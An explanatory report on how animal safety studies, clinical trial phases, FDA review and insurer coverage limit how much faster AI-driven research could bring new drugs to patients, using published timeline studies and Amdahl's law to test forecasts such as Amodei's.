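# Clinical trials and drug approval as limits on how fast AI can bring new treatments to patients

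## What has to happen before a discovery becomes a treatment in use?

Drug development turns a finding about biology into a medicine that doctors can prescribe. It begins in the laboratory and continues through safety tests in animals, trials in people and a review of the results by a regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Hughes, Rees and colleagues (2011), in *Principles of early drug discovery*, estimate that it takes 12 to 15 years to get from first idea to launch.

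Artificial intelligence (AI) has entered this process mainly at the start, where programs now propose disease targets and design molecules. How much sooner patients benefit depends on how the rest of those years are spent. People spend some of the time thinking, which includes reading, analysing data, designing molecules and trials, and writing documents. They spend some on physical work, such as making a compound or taking a blood sample. They wait for the body, because a side effect may take months to appear and a disease may take years to progress. They also wait for institutions, such as ethics boards, hospital contracts offices and insurers. These four uses of time often overlap within a single month, but faster thinking directly shortens only the first.

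Suppose a new drug is a daily tablet to prevent fractures in people with osteoporosis, a disease in which bones lose density and break easily.

| Step | Question | Who decides | Where most of the time goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Does this protein drive the disease? | Company or research institute | Thinking, physical work |
| Molecule | Can a substance change the protein's activity and still make a usable drug? | Company | Physical work, thinking |
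| Animal safety tests | Could the drug cause serious harm? | Company | Waiting for the body, physical work |
| IND and ethics review | May people take it in a trial? | FDA and ethics board | Thinking, waiting for an institution |
| Phase 1 | How does the human body handle it, and at what dose? | Company, under FDA oversight | Physical work, waiting for the body |
| Phase 2 | Are there signs that it works? | Company, under FDA oversight | Waiting for the body, waiting for institutions |
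| Phase 3 | Does it work, and is it safe enough, in a large group? | Company, under FDA oversight | Waiting for the body, waiting for institutions |
| Application and review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | FDA | Thinking, waiting for an institution |
| Coverage and use | Is it worth paying for, and does it suit this patient? | Insurers, health services, doctors | Waiting for an institution |

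### From a finding to a molecule

The tablet starts with an observation, such as geneticists finding that people born with a faulty copy of one gene have unusually dense bones. The protein that gene encodes becomes a possible target, a molecule in the body whose activity a drug might usefully change. Researchers then have to validate the target by showing that the protein takes part in the disease and that altering its activity helps. *FDA efficiency for approval process of COVID-19 therapeutics* lists the usual methods, from literature searches to experiments on genetically altered animals. A literature search is nearly all thinking, but an altered mouse has to grow up before anyone can measure its bones. Hughes and colleagues note that the supporting evidence may take many years to build up before anyone commits to an expensive discovery programme.

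Chemists next look for "hits", molecules that bind to the target at all. They can test a large library of compounds in the laboratory, build up from small fragments, or screen candidates by computer. A hit is seldom good enough to be a drug, because it may bind weakly, bind to other proteins too, or dissolve poorly. The chemists improve it through repeated rounds of designing, making and testing variants, a cycle described in *Incorporating targeted protein structure in deep learning methods for molecule generation*. Good software shortens the design step and, if its predictions are accurate, reduces the number of rounds, but people or machines still have to make and test the compounds.

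### Animal safety tests

The company now has a candidate drug, but probably only a little of it, so it has to manufacture a larger batch before safety tests can start, as EUPATI's *Making a medicine. Step 5*, part of a European training programme for patients, explains. Toxicologists then give the drug to animals and look for damage to organs, fertility and genes. They also track how the body absorbs, breaks down and gets rid of the drug. The company uses these results to work out a safe first dose for people and the warning signs that doctors should watch for.

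The length of these studies depends on the length of the human trial they support. The FDA's *M3(R2) Nonclinical Safety Studies for the Conduct of Human Clinical Trials* (2010), a guideline harmonised with the European Union and Japan, recommends dosing two mammalian species, one of them not a rodent, for at least as long as the trial will last, up to a maximum. According to EUPATI (2015), two weeks of dosing generally support a trial of up to two weeks, while treatment for more than six months calls for six months of dosing in rodents and nine in the other species. People would take the bone tablet for years, so it needs the full nine months. Faster analysis cannot shorten that time, because the purpose is to find out what nine months of dosing do to an animal.

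But the company does not have to finish every study before the first person takes the drug. Short animal studies are enough for a short first trial, and the longer ones can run in the meantime. Studies of whether a drug causes cancer take about two years on average, and EUPATI describes them as continuing alongside the human trials. When a study runs alongside a longer trial, it adds no time to the total, so speeding it up would not bring the drug to patients sooner. For serious diseases with no effective treatment, the guideline also allows developers to shorten, defer or omit particular studies.

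### Permission to test in people

From here the company is the trial's sponsor, which means it initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* requires a sponsor to have an investigational new drug application (IND) in effect before starting a trial. The IND contains the animal results, a description of how the sponsor makes the drug and keeps it stable, and a protocol for each planned study. A protocol is a written plan that sets out who may join the trial, what dose they receive and for how long, and what the doctors will measure.

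The FDA gives the investigational new drug application (IND) to a team that includes a physician, a pharmacologist, a chemist and a statistician. According to the FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, the team has 30 days to review it. The team can impose a clinical hold, which delays or stops the trial, but rarely does. For a Phase 1 study, the reviewers focus on participants' safety. For later phases, they also assess whether the trial is likely to produce data good enough to support approval.

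An ethics board, called an institutional review board in the United States, must also approve the protocol to protect participants' rights and safety. The sponsor may go to the board and the FDA in either order. It must return to both for any significant change, such as raising the dose beyond the plan or dropping a control group, and may make the change first only to remove an immediate hazard. Preparing the documents is intellectual work, as is much of the review, but even perfect documents would not shorten the wait for a board's next meeting or a hospital's signature.

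### Phases 1 to 3

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Doctors give increasing doses and observe how the body processes the drug and which side effects appear. In Phase 2, up to several hundred patients with the disease take the drug, and the sponsor looks for signs of benefit and common short-term side effects. Phase 3 tests the drug in several hundred to several thousand patients to establish whether it works and to find harms too rare or too slow to appear in the smaller trials. Trials whose results are meant to support approval are called pivotal trials, and most are in Phase 3.

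The phases generally run one after another, though *Phases of an investigation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, allows them to overlap. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70 per cent of drugs in Phase 1 move on to the next phase, but only about a third of those in Phase 2 do. A sponsor that started all three phases at once would therefore expose thousands of people, at great expense, to a drug that would probably fail. Sponsors also use the results of each phase to design the next. For example, they can't choose a sensible Phase 3 dose for the bone tablet without knowing how patients tolerated earlier doses.

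Enrollment and follow-up take up much of the time in each trial. During enrollment, staff find, screen and admit participants. This combines physical work with waiting for institutions, and in a rare disease it also depends on how many people fall ill. During follow-up, doctors observe participants after treatment starts, which is the clearest case of waiting for the body. A trial can show that the bone tablet works only if enough participants break bones, or would have broken them without it.

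### Why regulators ask for a comparison

US law has required proof that a drug works since 1962. Before then, a manufacturer could sell a new drug unless the FDA acted within 60 days to stop it. The law changed after thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, caused severe limb defects in thousands of children abroad. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to approve it because it lacked safety data. Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, these required manufacturers to prove effectiveness through well-controlled studies, obtain participants' consent and wait for the agency's approval before selling. Although the scandal was about safety, the requirement to prove effectiveness did more to shape later trials.

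It is hard to prove that a drug works because patients' health can change for many other reasons. Some people with weak bones never have a fracture. Others start to exercise, or fall less often, after they join a trial. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, the purpose of a trial is to separate the drug's effect from other influences, such as the natural course of the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Trials do this mainly by using a control group, whose results show what would have happened anyway. Its members may receive a placebo (an inactive imitation), no treatment, a drug already known to work, or a different dose of the new drug.

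Randomisation means that chance decides which group each patient enters. If doctors chose, they might give the tablet to their fitter patients, which would make it look more effective than it is. Chance tends to even out the groups, including in characteristics that nobody has thought to measure. Blinding removes another source of error by hiding from patients and doctors who is taking what. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for sponsors, gives the example of a drug whose effects reveal who is taking it, in a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. Patients who know they have the real drug may try harder, so the trial may not count as evidence that the drug works, however well the sponsor planned it.

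These requirements are stricter for some treatments than for others. The FDA also accepts comparison with past patients when the course of a disease is highly predictable, as in certain cancers, or when a drug's effect is self-evident, as with a general anaesthetic. At the other extreme, osteoporosis drugs prevent fractures, and a doctor cannot tell from a single patient whether a drug has prevented one.

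The sponsor must also choose the trial's endpoint in advance. The endpoint is the outcome used to judge the treatment. Where feasible, the FDA prefers a clinical endpoint, which measures how patients feel or function, or whether they survive. For the tablet, this would be fractures. Bone density would be a surrogate endpoint, a marker that stands in for the clinical outcome and usually responds earlier. The sponsor would have to justify using it instead.

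Even a well-run trial can mislead by chance. Suppose sponsors bring 1,000 drugs to a final trial and 100 of them work. If each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a working drug, 90 will pass. At the conventional statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing, so about 22 of the other 900 will pass too, and about one in five of the drugs that pass won't work. If every drug also had to pass a second, independent trial, an average of 81 working drugs and fewer than one useless drug would remain. The proportion of drugs that work to begin with matters just as much. If 500 of the 1,000 worked, fewer than 3 per cent of those passing a single trial would be useless.

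For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes how the June 2026 draft shifts the focus to one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which had been the exception. Strong confirmatory evidence would generally come from trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or of approved drugs that work in the same way. If a drug acts on an entirely new target, no approved drug works in the same way, so its sponsor would need a single trial with highly persuasive results. The FDA might set a stricter threshold where scientists poorly understand the disease and the drug's mechanism. The change may therefore help least with the most original discoveries, the ones people most hope AI will make.

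### Application, approval and use

When the trials end, the sponsor submits the results in an application for approval. The time from the first test in people to this submission is called the clinical development time. During regulatory review, FDA staff then examine the data and decide whether to approve the drug. Evidence that the tablet prevents fractures is necessary but not enough, because every drug has side effects and the FDA must judge whether the benefits outweigh them. A riskier drug may need a larger and more certain benefit. AI could speed up the thinking that makes up much of this review, but the FDA still makes the decision and follows its own procedures.

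Approval allows the company to sell the tablet, but insurers and national health services decide separately whether to pay for it. In many countries they are advised by health technology assessment agencies, which judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Ward, Hammond and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK*, point out that these agencies may want longer-term results in patients even when a regulator has accepted a proxy. A trial can therefore be long enough for approval but too short to secure coverage. Experts also review the evidence and write guidance for clinicians before a new drug becomes routine. There are few measurements of how long these steps after approval take. Ward and colleagues timed drugs from the first human studies to the licence, which includes regulatory review but excludes laboratory research and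 everything after approval, and they concluded that a complete picture was lacking.

The tablet is in use when a doctor prescribes it and a patient takes it. Every step before that involved thinking, from choosing the gene to completing the FDA's review. If AI removed most of that thinking time, what would still take time?

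## How long does each step take now?

A drug approved in the United States has usually spent eight to ten years in human trials and regulatory review. Review takes about one year, and the trials and the gaps between them take the rest. The research before the first human test is harder to time, but five years is a reasonable estimate.

Published totals differ partly because researchers measure between different start and end points. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* (Nuijten and van Gelder, 2026) quotes the usual breakdown by phase, in which successful drugs between 2011 and 2020 took an average of 2.3 years in Phase 1, 3.6 in Phase 2, 3.3 in Phase 3 and 1.3 in review, or 10.5 years in all. *Clinical development times for innovative drugs* (Brown, Wobst and colleagues, 2022) reports a median of 8.3 years, based on FDA documents for 405 new drugs. Both totals run to approval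 and so include review, although Brown and colleagues call the whole period "clinical development time".

Wong, Mooghali and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expedited Regulatory Programs and Clinical Development Times for FDA-Approved Novel Therapeutics*, measured the time to the marketing application and the time to approval separately. Demirci, Knicley and Fiorentino (2024), in *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, stopped counting at the application. Orphan drugs treat rare diseases, defined in the United States as those affecting fewer than 200,000 people. Jardim, Schwaederle and colleagues (2016), in *An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology*, timed only cancer drugs, and Ward and colleagues timed only antivirals. The most recent industry-wide figure is a median of 10 years in 2025, from *Accelerating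 Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials and sells health data.

Fewer studies measure time from a point before human testing. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* covers nine companies that brought a biologic, a medicine made by living cells, to approval, and it measures from each company's first financing. Aitken (2024), in *Evolution of drug development*, measures from the first patent or human trial. The Institute of Cancer Research in London tracked cancer drugs from patent to availability in Britain's National Health Service (NHS).

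| Source | Drugs | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuijten and van Gelder (quoted averages) | Successful drugs, 2011–2020 | Phase 1 | Approval | Average 10.5 years |
| Brown and colleagues | 405 FDA approvals, 2010–2020 | First human study | Approval | Median 8.3 years |
| Wong and colleagues | 340 FDA approvals, 2015–2022 | IND | Application | Median 6.0 years with an expedited programme, 7.2 without |
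| Wong and colleagues | Same drugs | IND | Approval | Median 7.0 years with, 8.3 without |
| Demirci and colleagues | 72 orphan drugs, FDA approvals, 2020–2023 | First trial | First application in the US or EU | Median 7.2 years |
| Jardim and colleagues | 61 cancer drugs, FDA approvals, 1998–2014 | IND | Approval | Median 7.1 years |
| Ward and colleagues | 48 antivirals, UK licences, 1981–2014 | First human studies | Licence | Average 6.4 years |
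| IQVIA | Industry-wide, 2025 | Phase 1 | Approval | Median 10 years |
| *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* | 9 biologics, 2017–2023 | First financing | Phase 1 | Median 5.1 years |
| Same study | Same drugs | First financing | Approval | Median 13.5 years |
| Aitken | New drugs launched in the US, 2014–2023 | First patent or human trial | US launch | Yearly medians of 11 to 16 years |
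| Institute of Cancer Research | Most innovative cancer drugs, 2000–2016 | Patent filing | NHS availability | 14.3 years |

The path shows little sign of getting shorter. Brown and colleagues found that times stayed stable through the 2010s. In IQVIA's latest series, published in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), the total fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024 and then rose to 10 in 2025. Small changes in this series deserve caution, because the 2024 figure has already been revised from the 9.3 years that Roland (2025) reported in *Global Trends in R&D 2025*. That revision is more than a third the size of the latest rise.

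### Research, trials and review as shares of the path

Adding the 5.1 years that the start-ups took to reach Phase 1 to the 2011–2020 averages for the later steps gives a total of 15.6 years. Research and animal tests take 33 per cent of that time, human trials (including the gaps between them) 59 per cent, and review 8 per cent. If Wong and colleagues' shorter medians are used instead of those averages, the shares are 38, 54 and 8 per cent for drugs outside the expedited programmes, and 42, 50 and 8 per cent for drugs in them. These estimates are rough because they mix medians and averages from different sets of drugs.

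The estimate of research's share is the least reliable of the three. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020), a literature review, found plenty of public data on trials and approvals but very little on the years before them. The figure of 5.1 years is based on nine companies. The middle half of them ranged from less than zero to 9.1 years, with negative values for companies that raised their first money after Phase 1 had begun. Counting from a company's first financing also leaves out any earlier years a university spent establishing the target. But if research took ten years instead of five, trials would still take up 45 per cent of the total time and review 6 per cent.

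Review takes up a small share of the total time in other samples too. It took an average of 12.6 months for Ward and colleagues' antivirals, a median of 6 months for Jardim and colleagues' cancer drugs, and 244 days at the FDA for the orphan drugs. The average time antivirals spent in trials rose from 41.7 months for those licensed in 1981–1992 to 78.4 months for those licensed in 2004–2014, while their review time showed no trend. Review becomes a major delay mainly when a drug isn't approved in the first round. Brown and colleagues estimate that drugs needing more than one round spent 829 extra days under review, or about 2.3 years.

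### The drugs that failed

Every study in the table timed drugs that succeeded, but most drugs fail. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) analysed 10,954 development programmes from 2014 to 2023, counting each use of a drug against a particular disease separately. Of the programmes that entered each phase, 47 per cent passed Phase 1, 28 per cent passed Phase 2 and 55 per cent passed Phase 3. Regulators turned down a few more, so the chance of getting from Phase 1 to approval was 6.7 per cent, and the durations in the table describe about one programme in fifteen.

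Failed drugs can lengthen the wait for a treatment that works. Suppose a company's first drug fails at the end of Phase 2, after 5.9 years at the average pace, and the company only then begins human trials of a second, which succeeds. Patients wait 16.4 years from the first drug's first human test, although the second drug took only 10.5. Companies often test several candidates at once, so the real delay may be smaller. Fewer failures would shorten the wait even if trials took as long as they do now.

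### Differences between diseases

Wong and colleagues found that drugs outside the expedited programmes took a median of 5.4 years from IND to application for heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol, and 7.5 years for neurology and psychiatry. Among the antivirals Ward and colleagues studied, HIV drugs took an average of 5.6 years from first human studies to licence and hepatitis C drugs took 8.8 years, but there were only seven hepatitis C drugs, so the difference could be due to chance.

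Development time can vary more among drugs for the same kind of disease than between kinds of disease. In Brown and colleagues' data, the quickest drugs took less than 5 years and the slowest more than 20, with wide variation within each therapeutic class. Antivirals were faster than the other classes, which differed only modestly from one another. The median for cancer or neurology drugs is therefore a poor guide to how long any one drug will take.

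Estimates of how long drugs for rare diseases (orphan drugs) take can depend heavily on how the time is measured. Brown and colleagues estimate that orphan drugs took 1.5 years longer than others, despite their smaller trials. They suggest that sponsors struggled to find patients, did not know how the disease normally progresses, or had to develop new endpoints. Demirci and colleagues compare their own median of 7.2 years with 10.6 years for orphan drugs in Brown and colleagues' data, but the two figures measure different things. Only the 10.6 years run to approval, and adding the FDA's median review time to the 7.2 years gives about 7.9. The 10.6 years also seem to come from a statistical model, since they equal Brown and colleagues' 9.1-year estimate for a typical drug plus the 1.5 years for orphan status, and a modelled estimate is not directly comparable with a median. Some of the remaining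 gap may be real progress, and some may arise because, as Demirci and colleagues acknowledge, their trial database could lack the earliest human studies.

### Are expedited programmes faster, or are their drugs different?

The FDA has several programmes for serious conditions. Fast track and breakthrough designation give sponsors more contact with the agency and let them submit an application in parts. Accelerated approval lets the agency approve a drug based on a surrogate or intermediate endpoint, and priority review shortens its target time for making a decision.

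Wong and colleagues report that drugs in at least one of the first three programmes took a median of 6.0 years to reach an application, compared with 7.2 years for the rest. The medians were 4.9 years for accelerated approval, 5.2 for breakthrough and 6.6 for fast track, though the difference for fast track could be due to chance. Brown and colleagues, who adjusted for the overlap between programmes, estimate that accelerated approval was associated with 3.0 fewer years between first human study and approval, and breakthrough designation with 1.3 fewer.

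Neither analysis shows how long the same drugs would have taken without the programmes, because sponsors don't enter drugs at random. A drug that shrinks tumours in most of its first patients is more likely to earn a breakthrough designation and also needs a smaller trial to prove its effect. The expedited drugs also treat a different mix of diseases. In Wong and colleagues' sample, 77 per cent of the cancer and blood-disease drugs used a programme, compared with 36 per cent of those for heart disease, diabetes and high cholesterol. In that second group, the expedited drugs took longer, 7.5 years against 5.4, but the group had only 22 drugs.

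Jardim and colleagues' cancer study gives more direct evidence that the kind of drug matters. The median time from IND to application was 58.8 months for drugs whose sponsors selected patients using a biological marker, such as a tumour mutation, and 93.5 months for other cancer drugs. Both groups had similar access to the FDA's programmes, and their review times were almost identical. Drugs with higher response rates in Phase 1 also tended to finish sooner. The total time for drugs with accelerated approval was only 6.4 months shorter, and the difference was not statistically significant. The study is weak evidence that the programmes as a whole don't save time, because only four of its drugs had used none of them and breakthrough designation was almost new at the time.

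The two fastest drugs in Brown and colleagues' data illustrate both explanations. Osimertinib, for lung cancer, went from first human test to accelerated approval in 984 days, and full approval followed 16 months later. Elexacaftor, part of a combination treatment for cystic fibrosis, took 1,043 days without accelerated approval. Its maker, Vertex, had already brought three drugs for the disease to market, each after more than 2,000 days in development. Brown and colleagues credit that experience for much of the speed. Accelerated approval probably saves time, because it changes what a trial has to measure, but the full three years is too much to credit to the programme alone.

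### Time inside trials and time between them

The average times for each step in 2011–2020 add up to 10.5 years, so any wait between Phase 2 and Phase 3 must be counted in either the 3.6 years for Phase 2 or the figure for Phase 3. The industry calls these waits "white space". Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed* uses the term for the transitions between phases.

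According to Roland, the gaps typically totalled 17 months over a whole programme in 2024, down from 32 months in 2022. That is about 15 per cent of the 9.3 years from Phase 1 to approval, compared with 26 per cent at the 2022 peak. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the gaps grew by 3 months in 2025. If the 2024 figure still holds, they now take about 20 months, or a sixth of the total.

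Other estimates are much higher. A sponsored article in Clinical Trials Arena cites a 2021 Tufts study that found an average gap of 17 months between Phases 2 and 3 alone for drugs without expedited review. pharmaphorum's *Leveraging AI agents to eliminate 'white space' in clinical trials* puts the gaps at 45 per cent of development time but does not name the study behind the number. IQVIA's figures are the better guide because they form a series with a stated total, but the estimates differ too much to treat 15 per cent as settled.

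The gaps between phases are hard to measure, partly because phases overlap. Demirci and colleagues found that a typical orphan drug went through three Phase 1 trials, four Phase 2 trials and two Phase 3 trials. From the start of the first trial to the end of the last, Phases 1 and 2 each spanned 5.4 years and Phase 3 spanned 2.7. Those spans add up to 13.5 years, but because of the overlap, clinical development took only 7.2. A sponsor waiting to begin Phase 3 may still be running a Phase 1 study of how the drug interacts with other medicines, so whether that wait counts as a gap depends on which trials the researcher includes.

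An IQVIA executive, writing in Applied Clinical Trials about the 2025 figures, attributes the gaps to late decisions about which drugs to pursue, poorly matched resources and teams that are not ready for the next trial. These problems are mostly organisational, but sponsors also need some of the time to analyse results and plan. Similarly, the time inside a trial includes setting up hospital sites and finding patients as well as follow-up. The gap figures therefore only partly measure the delay that better organisation could remove.

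### From approval to wide use

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether new drugs are worth their cost in England and Wales, according to *patent to patient*, a paper from the Institute of Cancer Research (ICR). The ICR found that the most innovative cancer drugs took 14.3 years to go from patent to NHS availability, compared with 13.5 years for moderately innovative ones (Medical Xpress, 2020). The least innovative took 3.2 years less than the most innovative, or about 11.1 years. These totals include trials and licensing as well as the NICE decision, so they don't measure delays after approval, but they show that novel drugs did not reach patients faster.

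Price can hold up coverage even when nobody disputes that a drug works. Nuijten and van Gelder give the example of Zolgensma, a gene therapy, in the Netherlands. It cost an estimated €138,875 for each additional year of healthy life, while the Dutch threshold was €80,000. A gap like that leads to negotiation, and closing it can take a discount of up to 80 per cent.

Even a drug that insurers cover takes time to spread. According to Nuijten and van Gelder, use of an ordinary drug often grows slowly at first, then steadily from the third year. Orphan drugs tend to spread faster because a few specialists treat most of the patients. Their use levels off once those specialists have treated the patients they can identify.

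The often-quoted figure of 17 years for research to reach practice covers much of the same period as the trial and review times above, so adding it to them would count those years twice. Subtracting 10.5 from 17 does not work either, because the remaining 6.5 years would mix research before the trials with adoption after approval. Ward and colleagues trace the figure to a review by Morris and colleagues, who chose it as the most likely estimate from studies that used different definitions, periods and methods. The figure is for health research in general, and nobody obtained it by following a set of drugs from discovery to routine use.

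## If research became much faster and trials did not, how much sooner would treatments arrive?

If research became ten times faster and nothing else changed, a typical drug would reach approval about four and a half years sooner. If research took no time, the drug would arrive about five years sooner, because trials and review would still take ten years. AI could also increase the number of treatments that arrive each year, since researchers who finish one project sooner can start another. The most optimistic forecasts depend heavily on this second effect.

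### The limit on a partial speed-up

Amdahl's law gives the gain for a whole task when only part of it becomes faster. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the underlying argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic applies to any task made of successive steps:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here the speedup is the old total time divided by the new total time. The improved part took a share p of the original time and is now s times as fast. The rest of the task, 1 − p, takes as long as before.

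A typical drug might need 5 years of research, 9 years of human testing and 1 year of review, round figures close to the estimates above. Research takes 5 of the 15 years, so p is one third. If research becomes ten times faster, s is 10 and the speedup is 1 / (2/3 + 1/30), or 1.43. Adding up the steps gives the same answer, since the total falls to 0.5 + 9 + 1 = 10.5 years and 15 divided by 10.5 is 1.43.

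| Change (illustrative) | Research | Human testing | Review | Total years | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Research 10 times faster | 0.5 | 9 | 1 | 10.5 | 1.43 |
| Research 100 times faster | 0.05 | 9 | 1 | 10.05 | 1.49 |
| Research takes no time | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Review takes no time | 5 | 9 | 0 | 14 | 1.07 |
| Human testing twice as fast | 5 | 4.5 | 1 | 10.5 | 1.43 |
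| Research 10 times faster, human testing twice as fast | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 6 | 2.5 |

Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold speedup in research. Making research a hundred times faster instead of ten saves only about five more months. Halving the time spent in human testing saves as much as making research ten times faster.

The maximum speedup depends on research's share of the total time, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If research takes ten years rather than five, the whole path takes 20 years, and making research ten times faster cuts it to 11. That is a speedup of 1.82, and even instant research would only raise it to 2. For drugs in the FDA's expedited programmes, trials are shorter, so research takes about 42 per cent of the total time and the maximum speedup is about 1.7.

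Patients would also wait a long time to benefit. If research became ten times faster in January 2027, a drug whose research began that month would win approval in mid-2037 instead of early 2042. Drugs already in trials would arrive no sooner.

*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that formal and theoretical fields may speed up most at first, and that other fields will speed up only as far as they can remove bottlenecks in validating results. In medicine, the main validation step is the clinical trial.

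Amdahl's law applies when speeding up the fast part of a task leaves the slow part unchanged, but better drug research could also reduce the time spent on trials. It might send fewer useless drugs into trials, which would spare patients the years lost to failed trials. It might also produce drugs with effects so large that shorter trials could detect them, at least for some diseases. The ceiling of 1.5 therefore applies to AI that finds the same kinds of drugs faster.

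### Speeding up the laboratory as well

AI can also direct robots and plan experiments, so it may speed up some physical work too. Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimated how much a research project would gain. They separated the work that technology can speed up from the biological waits that it can't:

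total research time = (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor) + non-compressible time

Their example is a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD, with 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading and analysing data, and 12 months of physical work. Three of the 12 months are spent waiting for biological processes, such as cell growth. They assume that a highly advanced future AI would make cognitive work 100 times faster and the other nine months of physical work 25 times faster, but would not shorten the waiting. The cognitive work would then take about a week and the nine months of physical work about 11 days. With the three months of waiting, the project would take 3.6 months, a tenfold speedup, and waiting would rise from 8 per cent of the project to 83 per cent.

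Both kinds of acceleration matter, because the project would still take 12.2 months with faster thinking alone. It would take 19.5 months with the twofold speedups that Hebenstreit and colleagues considered realistic for AI in 2025.

The factors of 100 and 25 are much less certain than the formula. Hebenstreit and colleagues took them from the upper end of the speedups in a review of 16 publications, and many of the largest were for single tasks. One AI system wrote an encyclopedia-style article in 8 minutes, compared with the 10 to 40 hours that human editors report. An automated chemistry platform ran 688 experiments in eight days, about 40 times faster than the estimate for manual work. But much of that speedup came from handling 16 samples in parallel, so a chemist who needed the result of one experiment before designing the next would gain less.

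Hebenstreit and colleagues also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to apply the factors to projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who answered about designing experiments thought the factor was too high, as did seven of eight for running experiments and seven of eight for generating hypotheses. The researchers were more open to large speedups in paperwork. Four of seven found the factor plausible for ethics approval, and four of eight for preparing manuscripts. One researcher pointed out that taking blood from 200 people takes a set amount of time. Another had to wait three months after an intervention to measure its effect.

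The sample was only eight people, and AI has improved greatly since they answered. Their doubts about hypotheses may soon be outdated, but their points about blood samples and three-month effects do not depend on how capable the AI is.

Some institutional delays fall between these extremes. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a study in which peer review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours per paper in each round. An AI assistant that halved those six hours would barely shorten the 17 weeks. Letting AI do the first review could remove most of the wait, but journals would have to change their rules.

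The tenfold result does not apply to drug development. The model covers a research project that ends in a publication, with no sequence of human trials and no regulator. It also assumes that only a twelfth of the original time cannot be shortened. For the illustrative drug, the answer depends mostly on how much of the nine years of human testing is spent waiting for biological processes. If everything else, including review, becomes ten times faster, the total falls from 15 years to 4.2 with a three-year wait, or to 6.9 with a six-year wait.

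### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, accepts that such limits exist but predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could direct experiments as well as analyse the results.

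Amodei's argument starts from the marginal returns to intelligence, his term for how much being smarter helps with a given task. Extra intelligence helps little when something else is the limit, just as more pilots do little for an air force that has run out of planes. He lists the likely limits: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, laws and human habits, and the laws of physics. In biology, the first three matter most during research, and human laws and habits also matter once trials begin.

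He still thinks research could go much faster. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of all progress in biology. He believes people could have made many of these discoveries sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so AI systems could pursue them at the same time. He therefore guesses that the rate of discovery could rise at least tenfold.

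Amodei doubts that research could become a hundred times faster, because each experiment takes a certain amount of time and researchers must run a certain number of them in sequence to learn things they can't deduce. He describes this delay as unavoidable and constant, but it does not limit how many projects can run side by side. In medicine, he argues, a delay of about one year "end-to-end for a drug", with many drugs in parallel and "a few tries", is compatible with radical change in 5 to 10 years.

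In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) uses Amdahl's law to reconstruct the forecast. If 90 per cent of scientific work is routine and AI makes it almost instant, while the other 10 per cent consists of insights that must come one after another, the maximum speedup is tenfold. But the model covers only mental effort. Liang treats clinical trials as an additional delay, and notes that they would take years even if an AI designed a perfect drug in seconds.

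A tenfold speedup for a single drug is possible only if the parts that stay the same take up less than 10 per cent of the original time. In the illustrative path, human testing alone takes 60 per cent. With Amodei's figure of one year for trials and review, plus half a year of research, the total is 1.5 years, a tenth of the original 15. Of the 13.5 years saved, 4.5 come from faster research and 9 from shorter trials and review. His argument therefore relies on shorter trials and review as well as faster research.

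The forecast can come true only if trials take about a year, few rounds of trials have to run one after another, and there is enough capacity to test many drugs at once. Asimov Press's *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response that takes the forecast as its goal, concludes that biologists would need to run experiments much faster and collect better data. It covers research on cells but not clinical trials, although the forecast depends even more on trials.

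### More candidates, the same wait

Latency is how long one treatment takes to arrive, and throughput is how many arrive each year. If ten times as many drugs enter trials and each still takes ten years to reach approval, throughput eventually rises tenfold but latency does not change.

Testing more drugs at once still helps patients, because most drugs fail. Suppose each candidate for a disease has a 10 per cent chance of success. If companies test ten at once and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or 35 per cent, which leaves a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. Raising that to 90 per cent takes 22 candidates. With the 6.7 per cent success rate that Chancellor found, ten candidates give a 50 per cent chance of at least one success, and reaching 90 per cent takes 34.

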